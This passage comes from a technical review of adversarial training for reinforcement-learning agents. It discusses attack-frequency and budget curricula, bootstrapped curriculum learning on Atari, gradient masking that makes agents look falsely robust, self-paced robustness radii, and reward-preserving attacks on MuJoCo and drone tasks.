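By 3 million steps, the linear and adaptive schedules gave almost equal protection, but the linear one had lower nominal scores on all three robots. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the replay buffer. If q rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 3 million steps and the buffer held the latest million steps, disturbed steps would make up about 17% of the buffer after the first million and 83% at the end. The agent would then get little practice at normal walking, and its updates would mostly adapt it to faulty motors.

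They also offer a theorem that expected return at the current attack frequency q does not fall if each change in q is at most ΔJ/L, where ΔJ is the improvement from the latest training and L is an upper bound on how much return can change per unit of q. A linear schedule can break this condition when learning slows. But the theorem concerns return under attack, which kept rising on Ant while nominal return slipped, so the buffer is the better explanation for the drop in nominal return.

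The size of the damage is uncertain. Between 1 million and 3 million steps, Hopper's nominal score fell 20% under the linear schedule, but HalfCheetah's fell only 3% and Ant's 1%. Hopper's score was no steadier under the adaptive schedule, dropping to 75.0 at 2 million steps before recovering to 97.5. The trade-off has firmer support from a separate test, in which Ayabe and colleagues varied the final q of the linear schedule from 0.1 to 1. Higher values gave more robustness and lower nominal scores on all three robots.

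The adaptive schedule does not always prevent the loss of nominal performance. When pretraining and fine-tuning used different algorithms, Hopper's nominal score fell from 107.6 to 73.6 under the adaptive schedule, while the scores for HalfCheetah and Ant rose.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, add a step between ordinary training and adversarial training. Their agent controls two cooks who put onions in a pot and serve the soup in the video game Overcooked. The adversary acts only before the game begins, making up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These changes reduced the scores of some ordinarily trained agents almost to zero. An agent that never serves a soup gets no reward, so Wang and Liu expected further reinforcement learning to fail.

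Their method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore starts with supervised learning. It records 20 games played by the trained agent in a tidy kitchen and adds the misplaced objects to the recorded states. The agent then learns to act in the edited states much as it did in the originals, and a second loss term keeps its behaviour in the tidy kitchen unchanged.

The training targets for the edited states are less certain than the agent's original choices, because exact copies might teach the agent to ignore the objects. If the agent chose between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the targets would be about 81% and 19%. The agent then trains with PPO for 8 million steps, starting from a mixture of tidy and cluttered kitchens.

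Wang and Liu do not report a version that leaves out only the supervised stage. Their closest comparison is an agent trained on the same mixture of kitchens without BAT. For agents trained by playing with copies of themselves, the table gives scores in the tidy kitchen, then under attack.

| Kitchen layout | Extra ordinary training | Mixed kitchens only | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 / 37 | 312 / 221 | 373 / 197 |
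| Cross | 400 / 5 | 392 / 91 | 460 / 196 |
| Double Rings | 325 / 39 | 304 / 154 | 373 / 138 |
| Double Counters | 305 / 9 | 331 / 88 | 353 / 99 |
| Matrix | 321 / 11 | 331 / 106 | 336 / 108 |
| Clear Div. | 550 / 5 | 540 / 114 | 612 / 248 |

BAT had the highest score in every tidy kitchen, so robustness did not reduce nominal performance here. Under attack, it did about twice as well as training on mixed kitchens alone on two layouts, and the two methods scored similarly on the others. Agents could therefore learn without the supervised stage, perhaps because the tidy kitchens in the mixture gave them some games in which they could earn rewards. To isolate the effect of the supervised stage, Wang and Liu would have to take the same trained agents straight to the mixed kitchens.

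### Attacking more often and attacking more strongly

Ayabe and colleagues varied the frequency of the disturbance, which is separate from its size. In the earlier example of two positions that need opposite actions, the agent can still tell them apart if ε is small enough, even if the adversary attacks at every step. A large enough ε lets the adversary report either position as the other, but if it does so on only 10% of steps, an agent that trusts its readings is still right 90% of the time.

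More frequent attacks can ruin a pretrained agent's training even when ε stays constant. Behzadan and Munir's agents had nearly mastered their games before the attacks began, but those attacked on most frames did not recover, even though the perturbation budget was only about one brightness step. This is the clearest evidence that pretraining alone does not guarantee success.

Nakanishi and colleagues varied the frequency and strength of attacks separately, without pretraining and with ε fixed at 0.15. On HalfCheetah, they attacked none, half or all of the agent's training steps. Nominal return fell from 9,083 to 7,782 and then 6,100, while worst-case return rose from 1,290 to 2,660 and then 3,329.

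In the Ant experiments, the adversary attacked every step, and its preference for the most harmful readings either stayed constant or grew during training. With a constant preference, three of eight runs settled on poor policies. When the adversary began by choosing readings almost at random and became more selective, all eight runs learned stably. This suggests that an easy start can provide some of the benefit of pretraining, but the sample is small. If the method made no difference and three of the sixteen runs were bound to fail, all three would fall in the constant group about one time in ten.

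### Pretraining length and the largest workable budget

No published reinforcement-learning experiment appears to have varied the length of pretraining before adversarial training, or measured whether pretraining raises the largest ε at which an agent can learn. Ayabe and colleagues used one length of pretraining for each algorithm and one ε for each robot. Wang and Liu trained against at most three changes to the kitchen throughout.

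The closest evidence on timing comes from image classification. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) tested a finished classifier on attacks made for earlier versions of the same network, and found that attacks from the start of training did little to improve robustness. Delaying the adversary may therefore save computation with little loss of robustness. But a classifier receives the right answer for every image, so the result doesn't show how much practice an agent needs before it can find rewards under attack.

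Learning well early in training does not prevent collapse at larger budgets with every method. When Nakanishi and colleagues combined WocaR with SAC and raised ε from zero during training, the agents learned well at first, then collapsed on all four robots as ε grew. The researchers suspect that the value estimates became more and more pessimistic because they were computed as if an adversary were present, while the policy was never trained against one.

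## Raising the budget in steps

A budget curriculum starts training with a small ε and then raises it, so that the agent learns to handle weak disturbances before it is trained on strong ones. Many robust training methods do this within a single run. Li and colleagues, for example, raised ε linearly from zero over the first three quarters of training. Other researchers train in stages, each with its own budget, and check the agent before moving to the next stage.

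### What a gradual start does

When a method adds a penalty to the loss, raising the perturbation budget ε gradually from zero lets training begin with the ordinary objective. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Radial's penalty for deep Q-networks is zero when ε is zero, so the agent mostly learns the task early in the schedule.

Raising ε gradually also gives interval bounds time to tighten, since in an ordinary network they can be too wide to guide training at the full budget. A small ε keeps the bounds narrow at first, and training can reduce how much each layer widens them as ε rises. Oikarinen and colleagues cite image classification, where a suitable schedule gave good results even though the bounds were loose for networks without robust training.

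Raising the perturbation budget gradually can preserve the reward signal for an agent that trains under attack. In the task that requires 100 acceptable steps in a row, suppose a skilled agent's steps are each acceptable with probability 0.999. An attack that spoils 20% of its steps reduces its success rate to about two in 10 billion attempts. An attack that spoils 5% leaves a rate of about one in 190, which is enough to learn from. If the agent learned to withstand each attack completely, and each stronger attack again spoiled only 5% of its steps, it could reach the strongest attack in four stages and still succeed often enough to learn at each one.

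Raising the perturbation budget gradually did not prevent ARPO's large losses or the collapse of WocaR combined with SAC. A fixed schedule raises the budget even if the agent has not adapted to the current level.

### Bootstrapped curriculum learning

Wu and Vorobeychik designed a curriculum that checks the agent's progress and discards failed training runs. They call it Bootstrapped Opportunistic Adversarial Curriculum Learning, or BCL, and tested it mainly on four Atari games with deep Q-networks. It works as follows:

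1. List budgets that rise in steps of 1/255 up to the target. Start with an agent that already resists the smallest. In most experiments this was a Radial agent robust up to 3/255.
2. Choose the next budget. The conservative version takes the next one on the list. The skipping version tests the agent at larger budgets and moves to the first one it cannot yet handle.
3. Train a copy of the current agent for 4.5 million frames, raising ε gradually from the previous budget to the new one.
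4. Score the result as nominal return + ½ · (return under attack at the new budget + return under attack at the previous budget).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the same starting agent, up to three times per stage, or five on BankHeist. The skipping version stops early if a copy passes a set threshold.
6. Keep the copy with the highest score and discard the others.
7. Return to step 2 until the agent reaches the target.

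A plain curriculum is the same procedure with one run per stage and no skipping. Direct training has a single stage at the target budget.

BCL can use different losses in step 3. One is Radial's loss with interval bounds. The other replaces the bounds with an actual disturbance, which the adversary chooses to minimise

Σₐ (probability of choosing a on the altered screen) · (value of a on the true screen)

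A separate copy of the value network supplies the second factor. With this objective, the adversary searches for a disturbance that makes the agent choose a much worse action. A common alternative is to search for any disturbance that changes the agent's preferred action, but the new action may be almost as good. To save time, the adversary takes only one gradient step from a random starting point, and the program stores the disturbance in the replay buffer for reuse.

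### Results on four Atari games

On Pong, BCL with the attack loss kept almost the maximum score of 21 at every budget tested. The table gives the return under the strongest of four attacks for each of three repetitions. The direct-training agents trained at a budget of 25/255.

| Method | Attacked at 10/255 | Attacked at 20/255 | Attacked at 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 9.9, −16.9, 18.0 | −20.8, −20.5, −0.8 | −21.0, −21.0, −19.4 |
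| Plain curriculum | −21.0, 20.4, 21.0 | −21.0, −21.0, −21.0 | −21.0, −21.0, −21.0 |
| BCL, every stage | 21.0, 21.0, 20.8 | 21.0, 21.0, 20.5 | 21.0, 21.0, 20.1 |
| BCL, skipping | 21.0, 21.0, 21.0 | 20.7, 21.0, 20.9 | 20.8, 20.9, 20.9 |
| BCL, Radial loss | −21.0, 21.0, 21.0 | −21.0, −20.9, 21.0 | −21.0, −21.0, −16.6 |

Every agent in the table scored at least 20.1 without perturbations, so the scores near −21 are not training collapse. The failed agents could still play Pong but had gained no protection at the larger budgets, which means a shortage of rewards is unlikely to explain their failure.

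Large budgets were harder to handle in the other games. The next table gives nominal return, then return under the strongest attack at 10/255 and 15/255. For direct training, it shows results for the most successful of three training budgets.

| Method | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.9 / 0 / 0 | 1,326 / 0 / 0 | 43,390 / 0 / 0 |
| Direct training | 32.4 / 0 / 0 | 1,271 / 6 / 0 | 39,890 / 0 / 0 |
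| Plain curriculum | 32.8 / 22.0 / 9.6 | 1,311 / 1 / 0 | 47,925 / 10 / 0 |
| BCL, every stage | 34.0 / 28.8 / 21.6 | 1,286 / 989 / 251 | 45,815 / 11,405 / 6,335 |
| BCL, skipping | 34.0 / 31.1 / 25.9 | 1,308 / 664 / 587 | 44,275 / 15,785 / 1,195 |
| BCL, Radial loss | 33.1 / 33.4 / 25.9 | 1,226 / 1,224 / 229 | 41,045 / 37,865 / 6,350 |
| BCL, Radial loss then attack loss | – | 1,215 / 1,011 / 962 | 42,490 / 37,665 / 25,325 |

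The combined method in the last row raises the budget with Radial's loss until performance deteriorates, then continues with the attack loss. On BankHeist, it scored 961.5 points at a budget of 15/255, where the SA-Reg agent released by Zhang and colleagues scored 16. Its nominal return was 1,215, about 8% below the 1,325.5 from ordinary training. On RoadRunner, its nominal return was only 2% below that of ordinary training. However, Wu and Vorobeychik completed only one run of the combined method on each game, so its reliability is unknown. On RoadRunner, they also had to cut the learning rate a thousandfold for the attack-loss stage, because nominal return otherwise fell sharply.

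The Freeway scores at the largest budgets may overstate the agents' skill. At 20/255, the three agents from BCL with Radial's loss scored 21.1, 21.2 and 20.7. The original Radial agent scored between 21.6 and 21.9 under three of the four attacks, at both 15/255 and 20/255. An agent that always walked forward would get the same score under every attack, and these agents may be doing something close to that. Wu and Vorobeychik left out another game, CoinRun, because repeating a single action did about as well as the Radial agent at every budget.

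Later methods have beaten some of these results without training in stages. On Freeway, Nie and colleagues' SortRL scored 27.2 at 20/255, higher than every BCL agent. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored 39,235 under a PGD attack at 5/255, compared with 31,305 for the BCL agent that used the attack loss and went through every stage.

### When nominal return and robustness fall together

Wu and Vorobeychik saw agents start to collapse when they kept raising the perturbation budget while training with Radial's loss. Large falls in nominal return often came with falls in robustness, whereas in a trade-off robustness would have risen.

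They therefore used nominal return as a warning sign. If it dropped below a threshold, such as 1,200 on BankHeist or 35,000 on RoadRunner, they repeated that stage from the same starting agent. They stopped after two consecutive stages below the threshold.

Because of the same concern, the score in step 4 gives nominal return as much weight as both attacked returns together. Wu and Vorobeychik call it crucial to include nominal return, because agents with high nominal returns remained more stable in later stages. Selecting only for robustness could favour an agent that resists the current attack but would fail at the next budget.

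### Curriculum, computation or selection

BCL differs from direct training in compute as well as in its sequence of budgets. On Pong, the conservative version used 66 training runs of about 12 hours each, or 33 days on one graphics processor, while direct training used one run. A fair comparison would give direct training the same compute, either as one very long run or as the best of 66 short runs.

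Wu and Vorobeychik made nine direct runs on Pong, three at each of three budgets, and none produced an agent that resisted attacks at 20/255. These failures could still be due to chance. If 5% of direct runs succeeded, all nine would fail 63% of the time, whereas 66 runs would include at least one success 97% of the time.

More computation cannot explain why BCL beat the plain curriculum on Pong, though. The skipping version used 18 to 20 runs and the plain curriculum used 25, yet only the skipping version was robust at 25/255. On Freeway, the two used similar numbers of runs, but the skipping version scored 17.6 to 21.5 at 20/255, while the plain curriculum scored 0 to 3.9.

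Discarding failed runs could account for most of the difference. The conservative Pong curriculum has 22 stages. Suppose each training run has an 80% chance of producing a good agent, and a bad agent makes every later stage fail. With one run per stage, the whole curriculum succeeds with probability 0.8²², or less than 1%. With three runs per stage, a stage fails only if all three runs do, which happens 0.8% of the time, so the curriculum's chance of success rises to 0.992²², or about 84%.

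Skipping also helps because fewer stages give training fewer chances to fail. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that it also keeps the agent from adapting too closely to small disturbances. But the results do not consistently favour skipping. On RoadRunner at 15/255, the conservative version scored about five times as much. Skipping cut the number of runs by 71% on Pong, 53% on Freeway, 44% on RoadRunner and 31% on BankHeist. The total fell by about half, but the paper's conclusion incorrectly states that the reduction was over 50% in every game.

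The comparison with the plain curriculum has other weaknesses. With the attack loss, the plain curriculum started from an ordinary agent and BCL from a Radial one. On three of the games, the two methods also weighted the usual loss differently. Wu and Vorobeychik did give the plain curriculum one advantage. Because its final agents performed extremely poorly, they reported its best agent from any stage. But they did not run the most useful control, a plain curriculum that starts from the same Radial agent and uses the same loss weights as BCL.

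Other results suggest that rising budgets help even without selection. On RoadRunner, two of the three repetitions of BCL with Radial's loss never needed a second attempt at any stage, so they were plain curricula. They scored 37,865 and 45,320 under attack at 10/255, while the Radial agent they started from scored 495.

The clearest comparison comes from Jumper, a game with program-generated levels. Wu and Vorobeychik trained PPO agents on it with skipping but only one run per stage, so they discarded no runs. The table gives the range over three repetitions on the training levels, except for the ordinary agent, of which there was only one.

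| Method | Nominal return | Attacked at 20/255 | Attacked at 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Direct training at 40/255 | 6.7 to 7.6 | 4.2 to 4.4 | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Curriculum with skipping | 8.7 to 9.1 | 8.4 to 8.6 | 6.0 to 7.8 |

The curriculum improved both nominal return and robustness. It took four runs of 25 million steps, four times as long as direct training. The extra training may account for some of the gain, but selection cannot account for any of it. On FruitBot, another game in the same collection, direct training at 20/255 worked about as well as the curriculum. The budget at which an agent needs a curriculum therefore depends on the game, and probably on the learning algorithm too.

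### Agents that only look robust

Some agents trained with Radial's loss appeared to resist very large perturbations because the gradients used by the attack were zero. Gradient attacks use derivatives to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and a ReLU unit has a derivative of zero whenever its input is negative. If all the units that matter are inactive on the unperturbed screen, the derivatives give the attack no direction, even though a larger change could activate a unit and alter the agent's action.

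Wu and Vorobeychik therefore tested their agents with several attacks. One takes a single gradient step from a random starting point, as in training. Another, PGD, takes 30 smaller steps. The last two try 1,000 random starting points and keep a disturbance that changes the agent's action. Each row of the table describes one trained agent, and the last column gives the lower of the agent's scores under the last two attacks.

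| Agent | Test budget | Single step | PGD | 1,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, direct training at 25/255 | 25/255 | 19.6 | −21.0 | −18.9 |
| Pong, BCL with Radial loss | 20/255 | 12.3 | 21.0 | −20.9 |
| Pong, BCL with attack loss | 25/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner, BCL with Radial loss | 15/255 | 12,120 | 41,045 | 6,350 |
| RoadRunner, BCL with attack loss | 15/255 | 40,815 | 4,845 | 42,560 |

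The second Pong agent looked perfect under PGD, but the random starts reduced its score almost to the minimum. The results for the two RoadRunner agents also show that one attack is not enough to test robustness. PGD had no effect on the first agent but removed almost all of the second's score, while the random starts did the opposite.

Even a test with the right kind of attack can use too few steps. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 23,820 points for Radial on RoadRunner at 5/255 using ten steps of PGD. With thirty steps, the released agent's score fell to 7,195. CAR-DQN's score also comes from PGD alone, so other attacks might lower it.

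The first row of the table points to a different reason why direct training failed on Pong. Even at 25/255, the agent learned to resist the attack it trained against, as did the other two agents trained at that budget. But this did not protect it from a more thorough search.

The training attack may have produced too narrow a range of change sizes. Its single step is 0.375 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and the program then trims the change to fit the budget. Even a budget of 25/255 is only about 0.1, so almost every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by the full amount. An agent that trains mainly at large budgets therefore encounters few small changes. One BankHeist agent trained directly at 15/255 scored 423 under this attack at 15/255 but only 229 at 5/255. A curriculum trains the agent at smaller budgets first, which may be part of its benefit.

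Vanishing gradients also interfere with training. Wu and Vorobeychik could not continue training their Radial-trained Pong agents with the attack loss because the derivatives were nearly zero almost everywhere, so the adversary could not produce useful perturbations. On FruitBot, they stopped training once the single-step attack no longer worked, since further training with harmless perturbations made the agents less robust.

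The Pong agents trained by BCL with the attack loss passed all four tests, which makes their robustness more credible. But the attacks in those tests all depend on derivatives or random sampling, and none plans ahead as PA-AD does, so a learned attacker might be more effective against these agents.

### How large each step should be

The budgets in BCL's list always rose in steps of 1/255, and its experiments did not test other step sizes. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) compared steps of 0.25, 1.0 and 2.0 on a simulated drone that has to reach a destination among moving obstacles. The budget limits changes to the drone's observations, so these numbers are not comparable with the pixel budgets in Atari.

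They started with an agent that had trained against a blended action adversary with α = 0.1. Then they disturbed its observations with PGD, raising ε from 2.0 to 5.0. At each stage, they tried to keep the agent's value-estimation errors similar to those of the previous stage. The error for one step is

TD error = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where TD stands for temporal difference. It measures how far the value estimate for one moment disagrees with the reward that followed and the estimate for the next moment. A jump in these errors suggests that the old estimates no longer fit what the agent is experiencing.

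The method takes a batch of squared, rescaled errors from the current value network and another from the previous stage, sorts both, and averages the differences between values of the same rank to get a distance. For example, the batches (0, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 9) have differences of 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. Training adjusts the value network to reduce this distance, and the adjusted network becomes the reference for the next stage.

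Panda and colleagues tested the trained agents with eight obstacles and a constant error in the drone's reported position. The agent trained in steps of 0.25 had the highest and steadiest rewards over 100 episodes. They argue that a larger step increases the errors abruptly, so the value network has to fit two very different situations at once and learns overly cautious estimates.

This is plausible, but training time could also explain the result. The main tests use an agent with a budget of 4.0. Reaching that budget from 2.0 takes nine stages in steps of 0.25, three in steps of 1.0 and two in steps of 2.0. If each stage had the same number of episodes, the agent with the smallest steps trained three to four and a half times as long as the others. Panda and colleagues do not report matching the total number of episodes, and they leave tests with independently trained agents to future work.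 They also do not show how much the errors jumped with the larger steps.

Similar error distributions do not guarantee accurate values, either. If one network is wrong by 1 in the first of two states and correct in the second, and another network is the reverse, their sorted errors are identical. The paper's guarantee for unfamiliar attacks has a related gap. Its proof assumes that similar sets of errors must come from similar situations, but a network that predicted perfectly in two very different situations would have zero error in both.

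The curriculum as a whole did well against satellite-navigation spoofing, in which an attacker feeds the drone a false position. With a constant position error, the drone reached its destination in 99% to 100% of missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust methods. One of those methods trained an agent directly at ε = 4.0 with a penalty like SA-Reg's. That agent almost never arrived, but it trained for at most 100 episodes. An agent without robust training did better than the other methods' agents, so robust training for one kind of disturbance had again made agents worse at handling another. The curriculum agent taken at ε = 4.0 had fewer and less variable conflicts with obstacles than those taken at 3.0 or 5.0, so raising the budget further did not keep helping.

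Skipping budgets worked in BCL, where the Jumper agents went from 1/255 to 40/255 in only four runs. BCL skips a budget only after the agent has passed a test at that level, so the next budget is never more than 1/255 above one the agent can already handle, even when it is 10/255 above the last one it trained on. In the drone experiment, the budget rose by 1.0 or 2.0 without such a test, which may explain the different result. Success may depend on how far the new budget is above what the agent can already withstand, which a schedule fixed in advance cannot take into account.

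## Adversaries and budgets that adapt to the learner

Training can measure the agent's ability and use the result to set the adversary's strength. Ayabe and colleagues' adaptive schedule set the frequency of attacks this way, and Andam and colleagues set the weight of a penalty. Other methods adjust the size of the disturbance. They change the ambiguity radius during training, choose an attack strength for each state, or vary the adversary's share of the action the robot carries out.

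### The marginal cost of robustness

Satheesh and colleagues start with ordinary training and enlarge their Kullback–Leibler ambiguity set, whose radius they write as ε, as the agent learns. Searching the set for the worst distribution of next states is impractical, but a standard result called duality replaces the search with a search for a single number β:

worst-case value = max over β ≥ 0 of ( −β log E[ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βε )

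The average E is over next states s′ under the nominal rule. The first term is close to the ordinary average value when β is large, but the exponential gives most of the weight to the worst next states when β is small. The term −βε penalizes large β, so a larger ε leads to a smaller β and a more pessimistic value.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The table shows how the worst distribution in the set affects this action.

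| ε | Probability of the bad state | Worst-case value | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | – |
| 0.1 | 26% | 74 | 88 |
| 0.505 | 50% | 50 | 46 |
| 1 | 69% | 31 | 33 |

The best β is also the rate at which the worst-case value falls as ε grows. At ε = 1, raising ε by 0.01 lowers that value by about 0.33. In the formula, ε appears only in −βε. A small change in ε also changes the best β slightly, but this has no first-order effect because the best β maximizes the formula. The slope is therefore −β, which Satheesh and colleagues call the marginal cost of robustness.

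The adversary can act at every step of an episode, and the reductions in return add up. The robust return falls at a rate of γE[β]/(1 − γ) per unit of ε, where E[β] is the average of β over the states and actions the agent encounters. With γ = 0.99, this rate is 99 times the average β.

### Where the radius stops growing

Satheesh and colleagues choose ε to maximise

robust return at ε − α(ε − ε_target)²

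where α is a pacing weight that controls how strongly the schedule pulls ε towards its target. Taking a small step in the direction that increases this sum gives the update

ε ← ε + step size · [ 2α(ε_target − ε) − γE[β]/(1 − γ) ]

with ε kept between 0 and the target. A neural network estimates β for each state and action, and the program averages its estimates over a batch. The radius grows quickly when robustness is cheap and slowly, or not at all, when it is expensive.

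It stops growing when the two terms in the brackets are equal:

ε_target − ε = γE[β] / (2α(1 − γ))

The radius therefore settles below its target whenever the average β is above zero. With γ = 0.99, an average β of 0.01 and α = 1, the shortfall is 0.495, so a run with a target of 1 ends at a radius of 0.505. In the two-outcome example, an agent trained at that radius would be prepared for the bad state to occur 50% of the time, whereas the target allows 69%.

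The shortfall also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies β by ten, and the shortfall also grows tenfold unless the experimenter raises α. With α = 1, ε would stay at zero for the whole run if the average β stayed above about 0.02.

Raising α shrinks the shortfall but makes the schedule less adaptive. If β stays constant and the schedule ends within 5% of its target, the measured cost slowed its first steps by at most 5%. The schedule can start slowly and still end near its target only if β falls substantially during training.

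Satheesh and colleagues' convergence theorem also includes the shortfall. The theorem bounds the size of the gradient of the robust return at the target radius, but one term of the bound is proportional to the shortfall and does not shrink however long training lasts. The theorem is stated for the final policy, but the proof covers only a policy drawn at random from the whole run. As with ARPO, a small gradient doesn't mean that the policy is good.

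The method's stated aim is strong performance at the target radius, so each result should be reported with the final ε. An earlier version of the paper left out the factor γ/(1 − γ). Omitting it would cut the shortfall in the example to 0.005, but the schedule would also respond only 1/99 as strongly to the performance lost to robustness.

### What a low cost can mean

Satheesh and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the agent has mastered the current radius, but β is also low when training has collapsed and the agent has little return left to lose. A robot that falls over immediately under any dynamics has almost the same return at every ε, so its β is close to zero and the rule raises the radius at nearly full speed.

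A further problem is that in these MuJoCo tasks, a given state and action always lead to the same next state, and only the starting position is random. Any distribution that allows a different next state has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from MuJoCo's dynamics, so an ambiguity set of this kind around those dynamics contains only them, however large ε is. The exact worst-case value therefore equals the ordinary value, and the best β is zero.

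With β at zero, each update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the target, regardless of what the agent has learned. Satheesh and colleagues report that ε rose smoothly from zero on all four robots, and they attribute this to the pacing weight and a limit on the size of each step. A β near zero would produce the same curves. If next-state values did vary, the exact β would grow without limit as ε approached zero, and ε could never rise in a run that started at zero.

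Agents trained with a fixed radius often scored differently from ordinary ones, so the robust formula did change training in practice. The network's estimate of β may not be exactly zero, and a program that averages over several recorded steps would pick up differences between states. Either effect could make value estimates more pessimistic, but neither corresponds to a worst case of the simulated physics.

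### Results with a self-paced radius

Satheesh and colleagues ran experiments on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Humanoid with PPO, DDPG and SAC. They trained each agent for 1 million steps with a target radius of 1, repeated each setup with five random seeds, and tested each policy over 100 episodes. The tests replaced 10% to 50% of actions with random ones, added random noise to observations, or randomly rescaled the robot's physical parameters, with the maximum change set between 10% and 50%.

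They compared the self-paced radius with several alternatives, including a radius fixed at a high value and one that rose linearly from zero to the target over the whole run. The table gives the PPO agents' returns when 10% of actions were random.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Fixed radius | Linear schedule | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 789.5 | 352.8 | 716.5 | 962.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,048.3 | 425.8 | 667.4 | 1,084.8 |
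| HalfCheetah | 1,168.0 | 1,158.1 | 985.2 | 1,834.0 |
| Humanoid | 588.0 | 499.8 | 599.0 | 680.1 |

A fixed radius cut the return by more than half on Hopper and Walker2d. The 95% confidence interval for Hopper is about 24 to 682, so some runs may have learned reasonably well while others collapsed. Satheesh and colleagues describe flat learning curves there and attribute them to disturbances that were too strong too early.

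As in the earlier comparisons, the damage depended as much on the learning algorithm as on the radius. With DDPG, the fixed radius raised the return in the same test from 473 to 663 on Hopper and from 929 to 1,381 on Humanoid, and made almost no difference on Walker2d.

The linear schedule did worse than ordinary PPO on three of the four robots. It may be a weak baseline, because it reaches the target radius only at the end of training and leaves the agent no time to train at that radius. Another schedule raised the radius only when the robust value stopped improving. It scored 795.5 on Hopper, better than the linear schedule and about the same as ordinary PPO.

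Across all tests and algorithms, Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over the alternatives, and the self-paced agents ranked first or second in 154 of 180 settings. However, 30 of the 180 settings involve Humanoid with noisy observations or changed physics, where no method averaged more than 340 points. Ordinary SAC scored 2,718 on Humanoid with 10% random actions but only 142 when the robot's physical parameters changed by up to 10%. A score of 142 is about what the collapsed Humanoid agent earned in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, so results in these 30 settings mostly reflect differences between robots that fall almost immediately.

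The PPO agents were weak even under the mildest change in physics, where ordinary PPO scored 1,083 on Hopper and the self-paced agent scored 1,280. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study, ordinary PPO agents with twice as much training scored 3,167 without disturbances. When training stops this early, a method that learns faster can look more robust simply because its agents are better at the task.

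The size of the losses supports this explanation on two robots. When the share of random actions on Hopper rose from 10% to 50%, ordinary PPO lost 69% of its return and the self-paced agent lost 70%. The corresponding losses on Walker2d were 75% and 74%. The evidence of robustness is better on HalfCheetah, where the ordinary agent lost 74% of its return and the self-paced agent lost 60% as the change in physics grew from 10% to 50%.

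Satheesh and colleagues' agents collect all their episodes in the undisturbed simulator, and the robust formula changes only how training values those episodes. The formula could alter which actions the agent comes to prefer, but the agent still experiences no new dynamics. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that worst-case disturbances help the agent explore by adding variety to its experience.

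The main tests also include no learned adversary that searches for weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' Ant agent showed that a fragile agent can look robust under random noise, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case at ε = 1, or at whatever smaller radius training reached.

### Attacks that leave part of the return attainable

A single radius for the whole task ignores the fact that the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. Schott and colleagues therefore set the strength of the attack separately in each state. For a given state and action, let N be the best attainable return without attacks and W the best attainable return against the strongest adversary. An attack is reward-preserving if an agent that has adapted to it can still obtain at least

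W + α(N − W)

Here α is the share of the gap that must remain attainable. At α = 0 the adversary can do anything within its budget, and at α = 1 it cannot do any lasting harm.

The narrow bridge shows why this helps. Suppose the only way to a goal worth 10 is over a bridge, and an attack of the maximum strength, 0.3, always makes the agent fall and earn nothing. If the chance of falling is proportional to the attack's strength and α = 0.6, the agent must still be able to expect a return of 6, so the adversary can use a strength of at most 0.12 on the bridge. In an open field, where the agent can undo a wrong step without losing any reward, the adversary can use the full 0.3. The agent practises against strong attacks where it can recover and still crosses the bridge often enough to learn.

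When there is also a longer and safer way round, α determines whether the agent takes it. If attacks use their full allowance, the agent prefers the safer option only when

gain in worst-case return > α/(1 − α) · loss of nominal return

At α = 0.6, an agent gives up nominal return only if the worst case improves by at least 1.5 times as much. In the earlier three-route example, the safe route lowers nominal return by 4 points and improves the worst case by at most 2.4, so an agent with α above 0.375 would never take it. With α = 0.3, the agent would take the safe route for budgets between about 0.29 and 0.70. At larger budgets it would return to the risky route, because the worst case is poor on both.

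Schott and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the budget is so large that the strongest adversary can destroy all reward everywhere, W is the same in every state. The permitted attacks then only rescale the returns, so the best policy is the same as without attacks. This prevents over-conservatism at large budgets, but, as they acknowledge, it also leaves the agent no reason to prefer safer routes. Their method therefore still needs a sensible maximum strength if the agent is meant to learn caution.

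In the grid world where ordinary robust value iteration avoided the path to the goal, the reward-preserving version reached the goal with α = 0.3. The algorithm starts with the maximum strength everywhere, then lowers it wherever the robust value falls below the required level and raises it elsewhere. It is only guaranteed to reach a locally stable solution.

### Learning how strong an attack may be

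A robot simulator has too many states to compute N and W exactly. Schott and colleagues instead train a critic, a network that estimates the return if an attack of strength η hits the agent now and reward-preserving attacks follow. A second network estimates the return when the strength stays constant, including under no attack and under the strongest attack. Both networks estimate returns for a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind the current version, so the permitted strength changes with the agent's ability.

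At each step, the program tests 40 candidate strengths and finds the largest one, η*, whose estimated return is still high enough. It then samples the actual strength from a distribution with 99% of its weight below η*. The critic therefore trains on many different strengths, but most attacks are mild. If η* is 0.3, the average strength is about 0.065, and only one attack in ten exceeds 0.15.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They trained an ordinary SAC agent for 20 million steps and then fine-tuned it for another 30 million under attacks on its observations, with three random seeds per setting. The attack uses the agent's value network to find the direction that most lowers the estimated return, and η limits the straight-line distance between the true and false observations. They left experiments with disturbed dynamics for future work.

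Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the range of test strengths, and α = 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at a constant strength were robust to attacks of about that strength but much less robust to weaker or stronger ones. The Atari agent that did worse at 5/255 than at its training budget of 15/255 had a similar weakness.

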